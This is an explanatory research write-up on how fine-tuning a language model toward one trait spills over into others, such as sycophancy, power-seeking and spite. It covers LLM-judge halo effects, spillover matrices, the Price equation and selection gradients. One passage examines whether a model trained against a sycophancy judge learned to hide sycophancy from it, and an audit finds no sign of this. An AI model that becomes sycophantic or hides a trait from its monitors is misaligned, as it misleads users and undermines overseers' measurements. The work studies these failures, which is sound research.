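Human raters have a version of this problem called the halo effect, in which their general impression of someone influences how they rate separate qualities. To avoid it, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) has language-model judges score one criterion at a time in its main experiments.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured the halo effect in judges that scored several qualities of each essay. Raw scores for different qualities correlated at 0.48 to 0.79, but most of this correlation arose because good essays tend to be good in several ways. After allowing for real differences between the essays, the average correlation was 0.26, ranging from 0.15 to 0.49 across judges. On two sets of essays that trained people had also scored, no model had a stronger halo effect than the more affected of the two human raters. The figures could be quite different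 for traits such as evil and sycophancy, but the same method applies. When two judged traits correlate, only the part of the correlation that exceeds what the responses themselves justify is evidence of a halo effect.

A more direct check is to edit the responses. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) requires a valid judge's verdict to change after a small edit that alters the quality being judged, and to stay the same after an edit that does not. In the revenge example, a researcher could add praise for the user to the plain response and leave the plan unchanged. The sycophancy score should then rise and the harm score should stay the same. Agreement between several judges cannot replace this test, because they may all respond to the same irrelevant feature. In five public datasets, predictors that used only the surface form of the responses reproduced 55%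 to 67% of the labels.

### Removing questions that measure several traits

*Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* tries to remove overlap from the test questions before measuring spillover. For each of 24 traits, the researchers wrote questions with two reference answers, one high in the trait and one low, then scored each answer on all the other traits. If two answers meant to differ in sycophancy also differ widely in narcissism, the question measures both traits.

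The researchers removed questions with a large gap on more than one unintended trait. A language model rewrote these questions, and the researchers kept the version with the least overlap. They then generated new questions, using the remaining ones as examples, until each trait again had 50 for training and at least 100 for testing. During the tests, the judge first checked whether a response contained evidence about the trait, and the researchers discarded responses that contained none.

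The rule removes a question only if it shows a gap on more than one unintended trait, so a question that measures just sycophancy and narcissism can stay. The rule also can't distinguish a halo effect from a real association, so it may remove questions on which two traits naturally appear together. Finally, it tests only the reference answers, and the traits may overlap more in a fine-tuned model's answers to the same questions.

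Scoring each trait on its own questions also helps keep the scores separate, because a judge's impression of one response cannot raise two scores. But a model that became ruder in all its responses could still lose points on several rubrics.

### Spillover among 24 traits

The researchers arranged their results in spillover matrices. Each row is a trait they tried to induce and each column is a trait they measured, so the diagonal shows the intended changes and the other cells show the spillover. They express all changes in standard deviations, after a transformation that stretches the two ends of the judge's scale.

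The experiments used four methods to induce a trait: a system prompt requesting it, eight examples of it in the prompt, supervised fine-tuning on 50 example answers, and reinforcement learning with the judge's score for the trait as the reward. The reinforcement-learning method, GRPO, samples several responses to each prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. The models were Qwen3.5-9B, its base version (before it was trained as an assistant) and the much larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B, though not every method suited every model.

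In the median run, the average change in an untargeted trait was 0.27 times the change in the target. This is close to a typical cosine between the trait directions of Nghiem and colleagues, but that may be a coincidence. The ratio uses absolute values, so random fluctuations increase it whether they are positive or negative, and it includes changes unrelated to the target.

To estimate those changes, the researchers fine-tuned each model three times on data that had the same format but targeted no particular trait. In Qwen3.5-9B, this neutral training shifted traits about half as much as typical spillover did. It made the model somewhat less caring towards users (−0.34) and slightly more willing to comply with harmful requests (+0.15).

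The study also tested several ways of predicting the spillover from supervised fine-tuning. The rank correlation ρ is 1 when a prediction puts all the effects in the right order and about 0 when it is uninformative.

| Forecast of spillover from supervised fine-tuning | ρ |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on the other models | 0.71 |
| A system prompt for the same trait | 0.58 |
| Average effect of fine-tuning on other traits (drift) | 0.58 |
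| GRPO on the same trait | 0.42 |
| Best forecast by Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.35 |
| Neutral fine-tuning | 0.34 |
| Correlations between traits in people | 0.32 |
| The mirrored effect (training on B to predict A) | 0.18 |

The drift forecast doesn't use the trait that training targeted, yet it does as well as a system prompt that names the trait. In Qwen3.5-9B, the drift mostly points back towards the base version (ρ = 0.88 over the 24 traits), which may mean that almost any fine-tuning undoes part of the assistant training. Neutral data gives a weaker forecast than drift, perhaps because the neutral forecast is an average of only three runs, or because answers written to display a trait share a style that neutral answers lack. Subtracting a neutral control may therefore remove too little, and subtracting the average of other trait fine-tunes may remove some real effects.

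### Traits that change together

To see which traits rise and fall together, the researchers ran a factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying variables that could explain the correlations among many measured ones. They treated each successfully altered model as one person taking a personality test. Each base model had between 73 and 89 altered versions, each scored on 19 traits. Before the analysis, the researchers subtracted each method's average spillover from the scores.

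Three factors appeared in all three models. The first combines narcissism, claims of superintelligence, risk-taking, power-seeking and sycophancy. The second contrasts agreeableness and care for the user with punitiveness and spite, and the third combines honesty and humility, cooperation and rule-based ethics. Sycophancy has a loading of 0.73 on the first factor, compared with 0.86 for narcissism, where a loading is roughly a trait's correlation with the factor. The number of factors is less certain than their content. The standard test supported four in Nemotron, but only one or two when the researchers used just the supervised fine-tunes.

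This grouping resembles the one among Nghiem and colleagues' trait directions. But in their Qwen2.5 model, the directions for sycophancy, power-seeking and confidence had almost no overlap on average. If the newer Qwen is similar, sycophancy and power-seeking increase together in its behaviour without overlapping in its activations. The two traits would then really be changing together, and a correction for overlap should not merge or cancel them. This is a guess, because nobody has measured both the directions and the spillover in the same model.

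### Why spillover is not symmetric

The angle between two directions is the same whichever one we start from, so if overlap caused all spillover, we might expect training on sycophancy to change power-seeking about as much as training on power-seeking changes sycophancy. When the researchers predicted each effect from the one with the trained and measured traits swapped, the rank correlation was 0.56 for GRPO but only 0.18 for supervised fine-tuning.

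Suppose training moves a model only along the target trait's direction, and behaviour follows the raw readings. For any two traits, the effect of training the first on the second and the effect of training the second on the first then have the same sign as the cosine between their directions. The sizes of the two effects can differ, because some traits are easier to train or to detect than others. If half the cosines are positive and the sizes are otherwise unrelated, overlap predicts a rank correlation of 0.75 between the two effects, rather than 1.

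Drift lowers this figure because it adds one fixed amount to every effect on sycophancy and a different fixed amount to every effect on power-seeking. A correlation of 0.58 suggests that drift accounts for about a third of the variation in spillover (0.58² ≈ 0.34), which would lower the expected value from 0.75 to about 0.50. If we also treat everything that differs between the three models as noise, the expected value falls to about 0.26. These estimates are rough, but they show that a value of 0.18 is only moderate evidence against a geometric explanation. A fairer test would subtract the drift from each column before comparing mirrored effects.

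Individual pairs are more informative. Training on honesty and humility lowered narcissism by 0.59, but training on narcissism lowered honesty and humility by only 0.08. Training on spite raised power-seeking by 0.43, but training on power-seeking raised spite by 0.12.

The example answers could explain such differences. Spiteful answers often involve gaining power over someone, but answers about gaining power can be polite. Training on spiteful answers would then move the model along both directions, and training on power-seeking answers would move it only along the power-seeking direction. The cosine between the directions would still be symmetric, but the fine-tunes would not each move the model along a single direction. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* acknowledges that its training data never displays one trait alone, and that it can't separate the effects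 of the data from those of the model. The forecast based on other models doesn't help separate them, because those models were trained on the same answers.

The model that writes the examples also matters. In an earlier experiment, the researchers fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.1 8B on answers that three other models wrote without being asked to show any trait. The Llama copies tended to move towards the traits of the model that had written their data, with a correlation of 0.90 for Qwen3-8B and 0.71 for GPT-4.1-mini. For Nemotron it was 0.38, no better than chance.

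### A judge and a projection that disagree

In a student project at Stanford, a judge's score and a projection moved in opposite directions. The project used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B on multiple-choice questions in which the user states a wrong answer as their belief. One reward depended only on choosing the right answer. Another also subtracted a judge's rating of how far the response deferred to the user's belief. The project then projected 200 new responses onto a sycophancy direction built with the method of Chen and colleagues.

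With the penalty, the judged deference fell and the projection rose, and a second random seed gave the same result. The project's audit ran the trained model's responses through the original model to separate the effect of the text from that of the weights. Without this audit, one might conclude that the model had learned to hide its sycophancy from the judge.

| Reward | Change in judged deference (0–100) | Change in projection | Part due to the text | Part due to the weights |
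|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | −2.97 | −0.06 | – | – |
| With deference penalty, first seed | −4.43 | +0.29 | +0.32 | −0.03 |
| With deference penalty, second seed | −7.48 | +0.22 | – | – |
| With deference and projection penalties | −1.69 | −2.76 | −2.01 | −0.75 |

Under the deference penalty, the whole rise in the projection came from the text of the responses, so there is no sign of hidden sycophancy in the weights. The judge's verdicts and the projection differed on the same responses.

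The judge and the sycophancy direction may have measured different things. The judge rated only whether the response accepted the user's stated belief. The project used this narrow rubric because a general one that looked for flattery gave scores near zero on these short answers. The sycophancy direction came from prompts that asked for flattery and praise as well as agreement. A response could reject the user's answer more firmly and in a warmer tone.

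Overlap between trait directions is another possible explanation. If the new responses were more polite or more emphatic, movement along those directions could have raised the sycophancy projection. The project measured only one trait direction, so we can't calculate a partial projection. The rise was small, about 0.13 standard deviations of the original model's projections with the first seed and 0.10 with the second.

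When the project penalised the projection as well, the projection fell by more than a standard deviation, but the change in judged deference was no longer statistically significant. About a quarter of the fall came from the weights. A trait direction that tracks behaviour in ordinary training may therefore stop tracking it once the direction becomes part of the reward.

### Why training changes traits it does not target

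Silver foxes bred only for tameness also developed floppy ears and curled tails. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) applies the mathematics of such side effects to language models.

Let z be the trait score of a response, and let T be the average score over everything the model might write, weighted by probability. After a training update, each response is ω times as likely as before. The change in the average is then

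ΔT = Cov(ω, z) + E(ω Δz)

This is the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe evolution. The covariance is the selection term, which is positive when the update makes responses with high trait scores more likely, whether or not the trait earned any reward. The other term, transmission, is the average change in each response's score, weighted by how likely the response is after the update.

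For example, suppose 20% of a model's responses are sycophantic (z = 1) and the rest are not (z = 0). An update makes each sycophantic response 1.5 times as likely (ω = 1.5) and each of the others 0.875 times as likely (ω = 0.875). The average of ωz is 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3, so the covariance of ω and z is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1, and the share of sycophantic responses rises from 20% to 30%.

A judge and a projection can disagree because they depend on the two terms differently. A fixed judge gives the same text the same score before and after training, so judged scores change only through selection. A projection at the last prompt token, as in the protocol of Nghiem and colleagues, involves no generated text, so it changes only through transmission. A projection averaged over the model's own responses combines both terms, which the Stanford audit separated into the part due to the text (selection) and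 the part due to the weights (transmission).

The selection and transmission terms can have opposite signs. Soubki and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-2B on mathematics problems and tracked 15 features from a sparse autoencoder. Over the first three updates, selection raised one feature's average activation by about 0.10 in each of three runs, and transmission lowered it by about 0.15. The average fell even though the model was writing more of the text that activates the feature.

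In their sycophancy experiment, a small Qwen model answered arithmetic questions with four options. Each prompt included a hint such as "My guess is B", and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. The researchers varied how often the hints were right during training. They tested the models on 512 questions with wrong hints and measured how much more often a model chose a wrong option when the hint named it than when the hint named a different wrong option.

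Models trained with hints that were right at least 50% of the time followed almost every wrong hint. Training without hints, or with hints that were right 10% or 25% of the time, had almost no effect. A random guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so copying a hint improves on guessing only when the hints are more accurate than that. Copying such hints is a good strategy for a model that is weak at arithmetic. The experiment shows how a correct reward can make a model depend on hints, but following hints is a narrow form of sycophancy, and some of the hints came from "another person" instead of the user.

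The Price equation accounted for the measured change to within 0.033 in every condition. This confirms that the sampling works, but it doesn't test a theory, because the equation is true by definition. Using the equation also requires the probabilities from after the update, so it can't predict what training will do.

The equation may explain why spillover was more symmetric with GRPO. If the reward is the judged score for trait A and each update makes responses more likely in proportion to it, then ω = 1 + η(z_A − T_A), where η is the strength of the update. The change in trait B is η Cov(z_A, z_B), and training on B changes A by the same amount. In supervised fine-tuning, the change in B depends on how much of B the example answers contain, so spillover need not be symmetric. Neither study tested this explanation, and in real models, how an update affects a response depends on more than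 that response's reward.

### What training selected for

Evolutionary biologists have a standard way to separate a trait that selection favours from one that moves along with it. Lande and Arnold (1983), in *The Measurement of Selection on Correlated Characters*, start from the problem that selection on one trait also changes every trait correlated with it. The total change in a trait's average is its selection differential, s, which corresponds to the covariance in the Price equation. The direct effect of selection on the trait is its selection gradient, β. For a set of traits,

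s = Pβ and therefore β = P⁻¹s

where P is the covariance matrix of the traits in the population before selection. The first equation has the same form as p = Gβ, and the gradients come from a regression of fitness on all the traits at once.

For a language model, the population is the set of responses and ω takes the place of fitness. Suppose sycophancy and warmth have a correlation of 0.6 across the original model's responses, and that training raises sycophancy by 0.5 standard deviations and warmth by 0.3. The gradients are

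sycophancy: (0.5 − 0.6 × 0.3) / (1 − 0.6²) = 0.5

warmth: (0.3 − 0.6 × 0.5) / (1 − 0.6²) = 0

The model became noticeably warmer to users, but only because training favoured sycophantic responses, which also tended to be warm. Joint regression on activations would measure something different, because it uses G, which contains the angles between trait directions, while P records how often traits appear together in text. Two perpendicular directions can still have highly correlated scores if the same prompts bring out both traits.

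*Life history traits and phenotypic selection among sunflower crop–wild hybrids* shows the difference in real data. Seedlings that emerged earlier, grew taller or had longer leaves were more likely to survive to flowering. Only leaf length had a significant gradient, which suggests that the other two traits were associated with survival only because they were correlated with leaf length. A gradient can also have the opposite sign to the total change. In a textbook example with insects, a larger thorax improved survival, but the survivors had slightly smaller thoraxes on average. This happened because thorax size is correlated with wing size, and selection strongly favoured small wings.

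The method has the same weaknesses as joint regression. *Regression Analysis of Natural Selection* warns that very strong correlations between traits, and unmeasured factors that affect fitness, can seriously complicate the results. The sunflower result therefore needs some caution. Taller seedlings probably have longer leaves, and a non-significant gradient for height doesn't prove that height had no effect.

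An animal's fitness comes from its own survival and offspring, but a training update to a language model also changes the probability of responses that never received a reward. In the arithmetic experiment, a regression of the reward on correctness and hint-following would give all the weight to correctness, because nothing else earned a reward. On the test questions, a regression of ω on the same two traits would give more weight to hint-following, even though every hint there was wrong, because the update reinforced copying. Explaining a change in sycophancy therefore requires both regressions, one on the rewarded training responses and one on new prompts. Soubki and colleagues calculate the selection term for one trait at a time, but their saved checkpoints would be enough to fit the gradients as well.
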